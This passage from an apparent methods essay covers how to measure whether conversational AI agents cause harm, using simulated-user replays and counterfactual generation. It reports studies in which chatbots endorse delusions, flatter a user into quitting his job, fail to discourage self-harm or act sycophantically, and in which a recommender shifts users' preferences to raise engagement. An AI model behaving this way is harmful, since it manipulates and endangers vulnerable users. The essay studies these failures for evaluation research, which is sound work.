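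They estimated these shifts from records of what a recommender had shown people and what they had picked. A neural network takes a user's history as input and predicts probabilities for the user's next preferences. The researchers assumed that users are more likely to choose items that match their preferences more closely, and trained the network until the choices it implied agreed with the recorded ones. To estimate the effect of a different recommender, they had it present items to a simulated user, drew a choice from the model, added that choice to the user's history and repeated the process. Presenting random items in this simulation gave an estimate of the natural shifts.

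Carroll and colleagues then compared how well the items users chose under a recommender suited the preferences they developed under it and the preferences they would have developed naturally. A large gap suggests that the recommender is satisfying tastes it created. They tested this on 10,000 simulated records of ten steps each. A recommender trained to maximise long-run engagement scored 7.49 for engagement, against 5.71 for one that looked only at the next choice. But the long-run recommender's items scored −1.09 on users' natural preferences, against 2.01 for the other's. When they penalised the long-run recommender for departing from users' natural and initial preferences, its engagement fell to 5.28 and its score on natural preferences rose to 4.57.

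Those figures were calculated from the simulated users' true preferences. When the network estimated the preferences, the unpenalised long-run recommender scored 2.05 on natural preferences instead of −1.09, so a harmful system looked mildly beneficial. The network still ranked the penalised version higher, which may be enough for choosing between two designs but not for deciding how much of a user's state a system caused. The researchers had also built a simulation that rewarded manipulating users, and they acknowledge that real people's preferences may change in more complicated ways.

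A person could scroll through random recommendations, but the equivalent baseline for a conversation would be an agent that sends random replies. A tenant who asked for a letter and received a recipe would be annoyed by the baseline itself, and that reaction wouldn't show how the evening would have gone without an agent. Carroll and colleagues also used a cruder baseline, the user's initial preferences. Applied to the tenant, it would attribute every change since the first message to the agent, including a low mood that was coming anyway.

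A natural course isn't necessarily a good one either. Carroll and colleagues treat natural shifts as one example of probably safe changes, and accept that their method will also penalise harmless systems. Without the agent, the tenant might have slept badly until Christmas. An agent that persuaded them to ring the sister would have departed from that course, as would one that talked them out of ringing her.

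## Replaying conversations with simulated users

A conversation with a real user happens only once, but an investigator can repeat one as often as needed with a simulated user, which is a language model instructed or trained to play the user. In a replay, the investigator takes a conversation up to a chosen turn, called the branch point, and continues it in two versions, one with the agent's original move and one with a different move. Both versions share everything that came before, so an earlier event in the user's life, such as a break-up, can't explain a difference between them. Chat logs hardly ever contain pairs of conversations with identical histories. But the result describes the simulated user, and it applies to people only if the simulated user responds to the agent much as they would.

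### From profile to comparison

The investigator first writes a profile of who the user is and how they feel before the first message. The tenant's profile might include a partner who left in the spring, a sister who lives far away, a loneliness score of 5 out of 10, and a tendency to believe confident statements. The profile must not include how the conversation turns out.

*Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) explains what goes wrong if it does. Developers often train simulators on logs. A program reads each complete conversation and gives it a label such as "ends up frustrated", and the simulator learns to write like the users with that label. But some of those users were frustrated because the agent in the logs was unhelpful. Given the same label, the simulator will write angry messages even to a new agent that answers perfectly. The paper calls this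 look-ahead bias. In one of its examples, an agent recommends one of two items at random. Users buy the better item 80% of the time and the worse one 20% of the time, so half of the conversations end in a purchase. If a simulator is given the labels "buys" and "doesn't buy" in the proportions found in the logs, half of its simulated users will still buy from a new agent that always recommends the better item, although 80% of real users would. Similarly, a tenant whose profile includes "becomes dependent on the agent" would tend to become dependent in both branches, and the replay would hide the agent's contribution.

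Their remedy is to fix only a starting state, z₀, and a rule for how the user reacts, *c*, such as having little patience. At each turn, the simulator draws a new state from P(zₜ | history, zₜ₋₁, *c*) and then draws the user's message from P(Rₜ | history, zₜ). An impatient user may then lose their temper with one agent and stay calm with another. Aquilina and colleagues instead used instructions that moved their simulated users up the four-step distress scale over sixteen turns. This suited a study of how chatbots respond to distress, but it can't show that a chatbot caused any, because the instructions required the rise whatever the chatbot wrote.

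The investigator then chooses the branch point, ideally by a rule set in advance, and saves everything the agent and the user have at that moment. The text alone may not be enough, because if the tenant's agent had stored a note about the sister, a branch restarted from the text would lack it. The test system in *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) also saves the agent's memory and the state of its tools, so that all branches start from identical conditions. It saves them just before the user's turn because it is designed to vary the user's replies. To vary the agent's move, the investigator has to save one step earlier.

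The next step is to replace the agent's move, which requires choosing a baseline and risks changing several features at once. If a language model writes the replacement, its style will probably differ from the original's too. A third branch, in which the same model only paraphrases the original move, would show how much of the difference in outcomes comes from the rewriting.

The investigator now continues every branch many times, including the unchanged one. The unchanged branch needs reruns because its recorded ending is only one of many that the same agent and simulated user could have produced, and the investigator may have chosen the conversation because of that ending. Suppose the unchanged conversation ends in dependence in 42% of reruns and the changed one in 30%, a drop of 12 points. If the recorded conversation ended in dependence, an investigator who compared the 30% with that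 single ending would see a drop of 70 points, from 100% to 30%.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how large this error can be. The researchers selected stretches of real chats in which a chatbot had behaved badly towards people with delusions, and had models write new replies at the same points. Behaviour linked to delusions, such as endorsing them, appeared in 86.2% of the original replies, most of which OpenAI's GPT-4o had written. It appeared in only 50.3% of GPT-4o's new replies. If someone had given GPT-4o new safety instructions and compared its new replies with the originals, they would have credited the instructions with a 36-point fall that happens without them. The researchers expected a gap because they had selected harmful conversations. They add that the original chats may have included instructions, memories or a model version that the rerun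 lacked.

The scoring should be blind, meaning that the person or program rating the user's state doesn't know which branch it comes from. The replaced move should be hidden as well as the label, since a judge who has just read a soothing message may find the user's next reply calmer than it is. The investigator can also copy the conversation, give the simulated user a loneliness questionnaire in the copy, and then delete the copy. This measures the user's loneliness without affecting the original conversation, which is impossible with a person.

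### How many continuations

Suppose the investigator runs each branch 100 times, and the simulated tenant ends up dependent in 42 continuations with the remark about the sister and in 30 without it. The difference is 12 percentage points, with a standard error of

√(0.42 × 0.58 / 100 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 100) ≈ 0.067

or 6.7 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about −1 to 25, so the remark may have made no difference. If 1,000 continuations per branch give the same percentages, the standard error falls to 2.1 points and the interval narrows to about 8 to 16.

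All 2,000 continuations still concern one simulated tenant. They give a precise estimate of the remark's effect on this profile, but they don't show how it would affect a tenant in different circumstances, such as one whose sister calls every Sunday. To generalize to other tenants, the investigator would do better to use, say, 50 profiles with 20 continuations per branch, and should calculate the interval from the 50 differences between branches, one per profile. Treating the 2,000 continuations as 2,000 different people would make the result look more certain than it is.

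The size of the difference also depends on how often the outcome already occurs in the unchanged branch. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) describes replays in which the researchers rewrote a single participant message and observed the next reply from each of four assistant models. An assistant that already volunteered the answer in most of its replies had little room to do so more often after the rewrite. Similarly, if 95% of unchanged continuations end in dependence, a more harmful move can raise that rate by at most five percentage points. The researchers changed only single messages because fully simulated participants had produced conversations unlike the human ones. This was a cautious choice, but a replay that stops at the assistant's next reply can't show what happens to the user.

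### SIM-VAIL

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used replays with simulated users who had psychiatric vulnerabilities. In its test system, SIM-VAIL, Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays a user with one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) and one of six intents, such as getting a belief confirmed, playing down symptoms or relying on the chatbot emotionally. Each of the 30 resulting profiles talked to each of nine chatbots three times, for 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges. A second model scored the chatbots' replies from 1 to 10 on 13 aspects of mental-health risk, including a general one called concerning behaviour.

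Concerning behaviour was highest with users who had psychosis or mania, and it increased as conversations went on. Among the models tested as chatbots, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score (1.02), followed by GPT-5 (3.02), and Grok 4 had the highest. Weilnhammer and colleagues also had 27 doctors rate a sample of exchanges. The doctors' ratings correlated at 0.49 with the automated scores and 0.41 with each other, so the automated judge matched the doctors about as well as they matched each other, though that agreement was modest. The three runs of each pairing gave similar scores (an intraclass correlation of 0.75), which suggests that adding profiles would provide more information than adding runs.

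For comparison, a simulated healthy adult approached the same chatbots with the same six intents, in 18 conversations per chatbot. The chatbots showed significantly less concerning behaviour with this user. Weilnhammer and colleagues take this to confirm that the risk was specific to vulnerable users. The result also suggests that a user's existing illness is a confounder in chat logs, because it affects how the chatbot behaves.

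Two branching experiments came closer to testing cause. They branched each conversation at the first chatbot reply that scored at least 7 for concerning behaviour and was followed by at least one more exchange. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was left out because it produced only two such conversations. Weilnhammer and colleagues report 518 branched conversations in their methods but 482 in their results.

In the first experiment, a language model rewrote the user's message just before the branch point to make it less insistent, for example more open to slowing down or getting help. The chatbot then answered both versions, and its answers to the rewritten one were much less concerning. In the second experiment, the model rewrote the chatbot's concerning reply into a safer one, and the conversation continued from both versions. The chatbot's next reply was less concerning after the safer version. According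 to the journal's *Peer Review File*, the gap was 0.68 points at the first reply after the change, then 0.74, 0.66, 0.63 and 0.42 at the next four. The decline over the five turns was not statistically significant.

Both branches were rerun from the same history, so the selection of bad moments can't explain the gap between them. The judge that scored the first reply could see the rewritten message, but the scores over five turns came from a judge that saw each exchange separately, and they show a gap in the same direction. But the instructions for the safer message asked for several changes at once, including less validation of harmful beliefs, more grounding and firmer boundaries, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. It also covers only conversations that had already gone wrong.

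The main limitation for this question is that both experiments measured the chatbot's behaviour, not the user's state. The gap could last for five turns without any change in the user, because the chatbot reads its own earlier messages and tends to continue in a similar way. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) provides evidence of this from role-play chats. The researchers kept the user's messages and the events of five real conversations fixed, and rewrote the chatbot's side in either specific, natural language or generic, repetitive language. The models they tested wrote better replies after the specific, natural version.

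SIM-VAIL's full name refers to "vulnerability-amplifying interaction loops", and one of its reviewers pointed out that a loop requires evidence that the chatbot changes the user as well as the reverse, with some measure of the user's behaviour. Weilnhammer and colleagues replied in the *Peer Review File* with two exploratory scores. After the safer message, simulated users pushed slightly less hard towards their intent (by 0.12 points) and appeared much more challenged by the chatbot (by 3.25 points), though being challenged isn't the same as feeling better. Weilnhammer and colleagues noted that the simulated users were instructed to keep pressing, which makes their behaviour hard to interpret, and that a conclusive test would need realistic simulators and validated measures of what users do.

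### Recording the simulated user's state

SIM-VAIL instructs its simulated depressed user who seeks dependence to turn the AI gradually into their main emotional support. If that user ends the conversation dependent, the cause is in the instructions. To find out whether the chatbot made the user dependent, an investigator would have to replace the instructions with a starting state and a rule for reacting, then measure distress, dependence and suggestibility in both branches. The healthy control users would be a good place to start, because any distress they show at the end must have developed during the conversation.

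Measuring the simulated user's state from its messages would again confuse disclosure with distress. Some simulators avoid this by keeping a record of the user's inner state that the agent can't see. Suppose the simulated tenant's loneliness is recorded as 6 throughout both branches, but the tenant mentions it only to the agent that asks. That agent got the tenant to disclose the loneliness but didn't cause it. If the recorded loneliness instead rises from 3 to 6 with one agent and stays at 3 with the other, the increase arose in the conversation.

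*EmoHarbor* (Ye, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) divides the simulated user into parts. After each reply from the agent, a "thinker" records how the user interprets it, what the user now feels and what they want from the conversation. A "talker" uses this record to write the user's next message, and an "evaluator" uses the whole record to rate the agent. The paper also compares automated ratings with those of people who had talked to chatbots about their own problems. One judge model's ratings of mood improvement had a correlation of 0.43 with the participants' ratings when the model was given only the conversation, 0.54 when it was also given the participant's profile, and 0.61 when it was given a record of inner states as well.

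*Mind2Dialogue* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a more structured record. One part holds things that change slowly, such as the user's values and attitude towards the assistant. Another holds the user's current mood and worries, and a third tracks unresolved goals and the history of the user's trust. The trust history would be useful for studying dependence. But the system is designed to produce training data, so its assistant reads the record before replying. A replay would have to hide the record from the agent, which could otherwise respond to loneliness that the tenant had never mentioned. Wang and colleagues also state that the entries are control variables and do not measure a real person's mind.

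*SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026) represents the user as a network of situations, thoughts, feelings, behaviours and bodily sensations, with arrows for what triggers or reinforces what. For example, anxiety might lead to difficulty concentrating. The networks come from 516 published psychotherapy cases. Before each message, the simulator writes out which parts of the network are active. Between 1% and 16% of the links start out hidden, because patients may not recognise or report them at first, and something in the conversation can activate them later. This makes the conversations more natural, but when a hidden link between a break-up and loneliness becomes active, the user may be revealing an old feeling or having a new one. Attribution depends on that difference, so an investigator would have to log the two separately.

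Li and colleagues trained the simulator by checking whether a second model could reconstruct the network from the conversation. As they point out, this shows that the simulated user behaves consistently with its network, not that people's minds work that way. The same problem affects every recorded inner state. If the rule for updating it makes a trusting user lonelier after an alarming remark about a relative, the replay will show that alarming remarks make trusting users lonelier. If a language model updates the record without an explicit rule, the update depends on a similar assumption that nobody has written down. A replay can still show what such an assumption implies over a long conversation, which is hard to predict. Investigators can also vary the rule and see whether their conclusion still holds.

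### Real transcripts as fixed histories

An alternative is to keep the user's messages as a real person wrote them. *DelusionEval* does this with 589 conversation excerpts, mostly about twenty messages long, from 18 people who reported psychological harm. For each message from the user, the model under test receives the real transcript up to that point and writes a reply. Another model scores the reply for 16 kinds of behaviour, including endorsing delusions and discouraging self-harm. The reply is not added to the transcript, so the next test still uses the original chatbot's replies.

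Replaying a conversation with different agents gives a realistic picture of how each would behave at the same moment. Behaviour linked to delusions appeared in 15.6% of GPT-5.4's replies and 50.3% of the rerun GPT-4o's. The rerun is the best comparison because both models answered under the same conditions. When the user had expressed suicidal thoughts, adding 350 earlier messages raised the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%. A replay that starts from a short excerpt could therefore make an agent look safer than it would be late in a long conversation.

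However, the recorded user can't answer the new reply. Suppose a man writes that he has discovered a new kind of physics, the original chatbot calls it revolutionary, and he thanks it and says he will leave his job. If GPT-5.4 instead suggests showing the idea to a physicist, the transcript still continues with his thanks for the praise, though he might have calmed down, argued, or switched to a more flattering chatbot. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluation is static and that the tested models might never have reached some of these points in their own conversations. *DelusionEval* shows which moves another agent would have made, but not how those moves would have affected the user.

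An investigator could combine the methods by having a simulated user take over from a real transcript at the branch point. The simulated user's profile would then have to come only from what the person wrote before that point. Using the whole transcript would reintroduce look-ahead bias, because the profile would include the state that the original chatbot may have produced.

### Fresh randomness and true counterfactuals

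The replays described so far draw new random numbers for every continuation. This is enough to estimate an average effect, but not to show how one particular conversation would have gone if only the agent's move had been different, because the random numbers change too. After identical messages, the simulated tenant might write "I'm lonely" in one run and "I'm fine" in the next.

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, hold the luck fixed. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token *v* a probability p(*v*). In their method, the program adds a random number u(*v*) to the logarithm of each probability and picks the token with the highest total:

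next token = the *v* that maximises log p(*v*) + u(*v*)

The random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, which ensures that the program picks each token with exactly the probability the model gave it. To generate a counterfactual, the program changes the earlier text, recalculates the probabilities with the model, and reuses the old random numbers.

Suppose the simulated tenant is about to write either "lonely" or "fine". After the agent's original move, the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.40, and the random numbers are 0.5 for "lonely" and 0.2 for "fine". The table shows the totals for the original move and two replacements.

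| Token | Original move (0.60 and 0.40) | Mild replacement (0.45 and 0.55) | Strong replacement (0.30 and 0.70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "lonely" | −0.51 + 0.5 = −0.01 | −0.80 + 0.5 = −0.30 | −1.20 + 0.5 = −0.70 |
| "fine" | −0.92 + 0.2 = −0.72 | −0.60 + 0.2 = −0.40 | −0.36 + 0.2 = −0.16 |
| Result | "lonely" | "lonely" | "fine" |

With this draw, the tenant would still have written "lonely" after the mild replacement, even though "fine" had become more likely. Only the strong replacement would have changed the word. The method also has counterfactual stability, which here means that if a replacement makes "lonely" more likely, say 0.7 instead of 0.6, a tenant who wrote "lonely" before will always write it again. With fresh random numbers, the same tenant would switch to "fine" 30% of the time, and an investigator might mistake the switch for an effect of the replacement.

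If the replacement has a different number of tokens, reusing the same random seed lines up the random numbers with the wrong words. Chatzi and colleagues avoid this by saving the state of the random number generator at each token. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) work with text whose random numbers nobody saved, and draw numbers consistent with what the model wrote. Both methods need access to the model's probabilities.

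Reusing random numbers can also make an average effect more precise. In the earlier example with 100 continuations per branch, the best case is that all 30 tenants who became dependent without the remark also did so in the matching continuation with it. Only 12 pairs would then differ, and the 95% interval would shrink from between −1 and 25 to between about 6 and 18. But when Chatzi and colleagues changed a captain's name in a story from Lyra to Maeve, the new version followed the old one for a while and then diverged. In a long conversation, most of the gain in precision would probably disappear.

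Mechanisms other than reused Gumbel numbers are possible, and they can give different answers. Suppose the simulated tenant writes "lonely" with probability 0.6 after the original move and 0.3 after a replacement, and the investigator wants to know in what share of the "lonely" conversations the replacement would have prevented that word. With reused Gumbel numbers, the share is half. If the randomness after the replacement is independent of the randomness in the original conversation, it is 70%. A third mechanism could draw one number between 0 and 1 and produce "lonely" if the number is below 0.6 after the original move, or above 0.7 after the replacement. No number meets both conditions, so the replacement would have prevented every case. All three mechanisms produce "lonely" at the same overall rates of 60% and 30%, so replays with fresh randomness can't distinguish between them, however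 many the investigator runs.

Ravfogel and colleagues make the general point that two models can agree about the results of every intervention and still disagree about counterfactuals. They defend the Gumbel method because it is simple and because psychologists have long modelled human choices as fixed preferences plus random noise. An investigator can at least decide how a simulated user's program draws its random numbers, but a real tenant has no such program, so applying the 50% figure to them assumes that their moods and impulses work like Gumbel noise.

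Reusing noise token by token can also preserve the wording of a choice but not its meaning. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which an agent meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In the counterfactual scene the agent meets a lion, and option 2 is now to confront it. Reusing the noise makes "2" the likely choice again, which turns a cautious player into a reckless one. The same could happen to the tenant, who might answer "yes" to "Are you coping?" and, with the same noise, "yes" to "Are you feeling low?" The paper proposes carrying over the meaning of the choice, such as caution, and then picking words that express it in the new context. Someone has to decide in advance which meanings count, including whether the tenant's "yes, I'm coping" expressed contentment, politeness or a wish to be left alone.

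## How closely simulated users respond like people

Suppose that, in a replay, the remark about the sister raises the share of simulated tenants who become dependent from 30% to 42%. Whether it would do the same to people depends on how closely simulated tenants react like people. Investigators can check whether a simulated user's messages look real, or whether changing the agent's move changes the simulated user's state as much as it would change a person's.

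The second test matters more here because a replay subtracts one branch's rate from the other's. If simulated tenants are ten points too likely to become dependent in both branches, the error cancels out. But if their rate is the same in both branches, the replay will miss an effect that people would have shown, even when the overall rate is right.

### Looking real and reacting realistically

*UXSim* (2026) describes a program that simulates people using a search engine, and states that the best test of such behaviour is whether an expert believes it. Ten graduate students rated the plausibility of the program's search logs at 4.4 out of 5, and that of a simpler program's logs at 2.1. These ratings show which program was more believable, but not whether either would react to a different search engine as people do.

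Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether the same simulated answers matched people's real answers and reproduced the effects of an experiment. The experiment had tried 11 ways of influencing climate attitudes on 59,508 people in 62 countries, and three small language models answered on behalf of each participant. The simulated answers missed the real ones by 24 to 26 points out of 100, about as much as simple regression models fitted to human answers (23 to 24 points). But the language models misjudged the average effects by about 9 points, compared with 4 for the regressions. Across countries, the rank correlation between error in the answers and error in the effects was 0.10. When Li and Ji chose the prompt that gave the most realistic answers in the control group, the estimated effects got worse in eight of nine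 combinations of model and outcome.

They also found that belief in climate change and climate action had a correlation of 0.11 among people but 0.39 in one model's answers. The model seems to have predicted what people would do from what they believed. The same problem could affect simulations of vulnerable users. For example, a simulated tenant might stop ringing their sister because they have just written that they feel lonely, although many lonely people do ring. If distress and dependence rise together in a replay, the pattern may come only from the model's tendency to link them.

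Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, applied the second test to conversations. Huang collected real chats in which the chatbot had either challenged or endorsed something the user had said, and had language models write the user's next message. The measure is the difference between two differences:

D = [P(pushback after challenge) − P(pushback after endorsement)] for simulated users − the same for real users

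D is zero for a simulator that is too argumentative by the same amount in both situations, and negative for one that reacts less than people do.

| Who replies | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% | 12.3 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 8.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | 17.0 points |
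| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 19.8 points |

The first two rows cover 1,777 conversations, while the Claude models answered only about 200. Luna's overall rate of pushback is closer to the human rate than the two Claude models' rates are, but it is the only rate that doesn't change with the chatbot's behaviour. When Huang showed Luna examples of real users' messages, its overall rate moved closer to the human one but still didn't change with the chatbot's behaviour.

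Luna did react to whether the chatbot was right. When the chatbot endorsed a claim, Luna pushed back 16.2% of the time if the claim was judged correct and 58.1% if it was judged incorrect, compared with 7.2% and 12.2% for real users. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the chatbot agreed. The real user repeated the argument, while Luna, playing the same user, refuted it. A simulated user that corrects its own mistakes after the agent agrees with them is poorly suited to studying suggestibility.

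Huang's result is less clear-cut than it looks in the table. Nobody randomised the challenges, and a language model did the labelling. After a challenge, Luna often wrote something like "I meant ...", and about half of these replies were insistence phrased differently. Counting them as pushback shrinks the gap from 12 points to between 5 and 8. Huang also cites a more favourable result from *PRISM-X* (2026), in which the answers of participants and their simulated twins had similar slopes. Sensitivity therefore seems to vary between simulators, so investigators have to measure it for the one they use.

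### Agreeable users and unmoved users

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators play airline and retail customers with the same tasks and the same agent. On a 0-to-100 index of similarity to people, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, while people were polite in 15% of theirs. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. Trying to fix one simulator by giving it a persona based on these findings lowered its score from 70.9 to 64.6.

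A simulated user's agreeableness can make a replay overstate or understate the effect of a remark. A simulated tenant who agrees with everything will accept the remark about the sister more readily than a person would, so the replay overstates the tenant's suggestibility. A simulated tenant who stays cheerful whatever the agent writes will not show the distress that the remark would cause in a person.

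Simulated users also talk about themselves too freely. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) compared seven ways of simulating users with 1,000 real conversations in 16 domains. The simulated users tended to reveal more about their relationships, past and plans than the real ones, and they expressed more joy and gave more positive feedback. If a simulated tenant mentions the break-up in the first message, the replay would not show how the agent's questions lead a more reticent person to disclose it.

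*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compares how often 24 simulators and real users showed various patterns of behaviour. On a scale where 0 means identical, two groups of real users differed by 0.03 on coding tasks and 0.02 on writing tasks, while the closest simulators differed from real users by 0.25 on coding and 0.41 on writing. Combining two simulators with complementary habits matched real users more closely than using either alone, but a realistic mixture of behaviours meets only the first test.

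Most of these comparisons concern customer service, coding, writing or search. Liu and colleagues used only 62 conversations about mental health, and the emotion labels came from the text of the messages.

*Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (Cohen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared what drives the outcome in 2,000 simulated conversations and in a parallel study with 290 people. The user either negotiated for a job or talked to an agent that had a reason to hide something. In the simulations, the user's personality strongly influenced the results. With people, the agent's traits mattered much more, especially whether it showed its reasoning. A replay with this bias would make the tenant's temperament look responsible for harm that the agent had done. Part of the contrast may come from the study's design, though. Half the simulated users had instructions to be highly agreeable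 and half to be disagreeable, whereas 265 of the 290 participants were agreeable, so there was little variation among them from which to measure that trait's effect.

Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (November 2026) reported a similar imbalance in *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*. They simulated 23,400 conversations with assistants that were neutral, prosocial or sycophantic. The sycophantic assistant had instructions to put the user's comfort first, go along with them and not steer them towards other people or professional help. The main outcome was the share of user messages that treated the assistant as having a mind, for instance by confiding in it or asking what it thought.

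The sycophantic assistant raised that share by only 1.0 percentage point, even though its own behavior clearly changed. The share of its messages that presented it as having a mind rose by 15.2 points. In contrast, describing the simulated user as anxious about close relationships raised the main outcome by 13.4 points. The simulated users followed their own instructions and hardly reacted to how the assistant behaved.

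Yan and colleagues warn against reading this small response as evidence that a sycophantic assistant is safe for people. They did not measure dependence or harm, and no conversation went beyond ten exchanges. People do react to sycophancy on other measures. In the experiments Tappin discusses, participants became more convinced that they were right in a quarrel. When simulated users don't react to a move, the move may be harmless, or the simulator may be unable to show its effect. To tell which, an investigator can include a move known to affect people and see whether the simulated users react to it.

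### Profiles and instructions that fix the outcome

When a simulated user's profile scripts their decline, the agent's behavior cannot change it. For example, Aquilina and colleagues scripted a fixed rise in distress, which would stay the same even if the agent were kinder.

Training on labels from finished conversations has a similar effect, called look-ahead bias, even when nobody intends a script. Tennenholtz and colleagues derived a formula for its size. Suppose half the tenants in the logs received the remark about the sister and half received a gentler reply, and that 60% of the first group and 20% of the second became dependent. If the investigator assigns the label "becomes dependent" to 40% of simulated tenants, matching the overall rate in the logs, then 40% will become dependent after either reply. The simulation will show no difference between the replies, although the true difference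 is 40 percentage points.

In general, the simulated probability of a conversation differs from its real probability by the factor

E_z [ ∏ₜ P(z | Hₜ) / P(z | Hₜ, Aₜ) ]

where *z* is the label, Hₜ is the history before the agent's message Aₜ, the probabilities are those in the logs, and the average is over the labels that the conversation could receive. The numerator is the probability of the label before the agent's message, and the denominator is its probability once the message is known. For tenants who become dependent after the remark, the factor is 0.4/0.6, so the simulator produces these conversations two-thirds as often as it should. After the gentler reply it is 0.4/0.2, or twice as often as it should. The factor equals 1 if the agent's messages carry no information about the label, which is true of traits that were fixed before the conversation began. The new agent's policy doesn't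 appear in the formula at all, because the bias comes entirely from the agent in the logs.

The errors compound because the factor is a product over turns. Tennenholtz and colleagues tested this with shopping assistants that the simulators had not been trained with. With the usual label-trained simulator, the variance in the number of words a user wrote was 1.76 times the human figure in two-turn conversations and 7.19 times in conversations of six or more turns.

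The bias also reversed a comparison between assistants. Real users expressed negative sentiment slightly less often with a terse assistant than with a long-winded one (11.9% against 13.4%), but the label-trained simulator expressed negative sentiment much more often with the terse assistant (26.8% against 18.0%). A better simulator, which updated the user's state at each turn, came within half a percentage point of the real users' rate for each assistant. However, its input included the agent's instructions, which a real user never sees.

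An adversarial simulator, which is instructed to look for an agent's failures, predetermines the outcome in another way. If the agent gives a safer reply, the simulated user pushes harder for a harmful one, so the two branches may end up alike even though a person would have calmed down. SIM-VAIL has some of this problem because its simulated users are instructed to keep pressing. Such a simulator is good at finding moves worth testing, but the failure rate it produces depends on how hard it pushes, so it doesn't show how often ordinary users would come to harm.

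### When changing the move changes the tenant

Even a neutral profile leaves most of a user's life unspecified, and a language model fills the gaps with whatever fits the text. Gui and Toubia (2025) show in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* how this can spoil an experiment. They had GPT-4o-mini play a grocery shopper and varied the prices of 40 products between zero and twice the normal price. When the price was higher, the model also filled in higher prices for the shopper's last purchase and for competing products. In a real experiment, changing the current price can't change what someone paid in the past. About 1,000 people who answered the same kind of question bought less as prices rose, but the simulated shoppers bought more at first and then less.

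The remark about the sister could do the same to the tenant. People are more likely to write that a sister "has often pulled away for good" when she really has. With the remark in the conversation, the model may simulate a tenant whose sister is estranged when it would otherwise have simulated one whose sister is busy. Suppose tenants with an estranged sister score 7 for loneliness and those with a busy sister score 4, whatever the agent writes. If the sister is estranged in 30% of continuations without the remark and 70% with it, the average scores are 4.9 and 6.1. The remark appears to add 1.2 points of loneliness although it makes nobody lonelier. Giving both branches the same history doesn't prevent this, because the history doesn't include the reason the sister stopped ringing.

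Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) call this user drift in *The Illusion of Intervention*. They argue that it makes a simulated experiment more like an observational study, because the two branches end up with different kinds of people.

Adding the missing facts to the profile doesn't always make simulated users more realistic. When Gui and Toubia stated the price of a competing product, their simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than the competitor and never otherwise, a rule that real shoppers don't follow. Psychologists call this focalism, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever one's attention has been drawn to. A tenant whose profile describes the sister as fond of them but busy might likewise dwell on her and overreact to any mention of her. When Gui and Toubia expanded the profile from 14 variables to 30, the predictions first improved and then got worse.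 Lin and colleagues found that adding traits closely related to the experiment reduced drift, while less relevant traits helped inconsistently and sometimes increased it.

Gui and Toubia recommend telling the model about the experiment instead, including the fact that the price is random. This reduced the error for every GPT model they tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. Their new prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert who predicts customers' behavior, which may account for some of the improvement. The approach would be better suited to a model that predicts the tenant's loneliness score than to one that writes the tenant's messages, because an ordinary tenant wouldn't know that a coin decided the agent's reply.

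### One model in several roles

If the same model family plays the user, the agent and the judge, all three may be wrong in the same way about what comforts people. For example, the agent writes "that sounds really hard", the simulated tenant calms down because conversations in the training data often go that way, and the judge records an improvement. In the simulations by Cohen and colleagues, GPT-4o played both sides. Huang's judge was GPT-6.1 Sol, which was also one of the simulators. In SIM-VAIL, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played every user and also had the lowest risk score as a chatbot. It may well have been the safest, but a rerun with another company's model as the user would make that more convincing.

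Some studies use different models for different roles. Yan and colleagues never let one model play both sides of a conversation. Tennenholtz and colleagues found that simulators matched their written profiles more closely than real users matched theirs, with a Gemini judge scoring the simulators 0.90 and the real users 0.72. When they repeated the check with GPT-5.6 as the judge, the scores were 0.86 and 0.58, so a Gemini bias toward text from its own model family can't explain the result.

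### Checks on a replay

Clinicians can judge whether a simulated user resembles a patient, and some have. But the clinically trained raters in the study by Aquilina and colleagues judged only what each message expressed, and their ratings agreed less well with the intended presence of delusions (0.57) than with the intended level of distress. For a replay, clinicians would need to read both versions of the agent's move and judge whether a patient would react to them as differently as the simulated user did. Their judgment would still be a guess, because nobody would have observed a patient's reaction.

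Researchers now fairly often use several models to play the user, which can expose a fragile result. In the study by Yan and colleagues, describing the user as anxious about relationships had an effect of 24.0 points when Claude Haiku 5.5 played the user and 1.6 when GPT-6.1 Sol did. Agreement between models is weaker evidence, because they can share a flaw. The response to sycophancy was small with all four user models, and Mehri and colleagues found that most simulators behave much alike.

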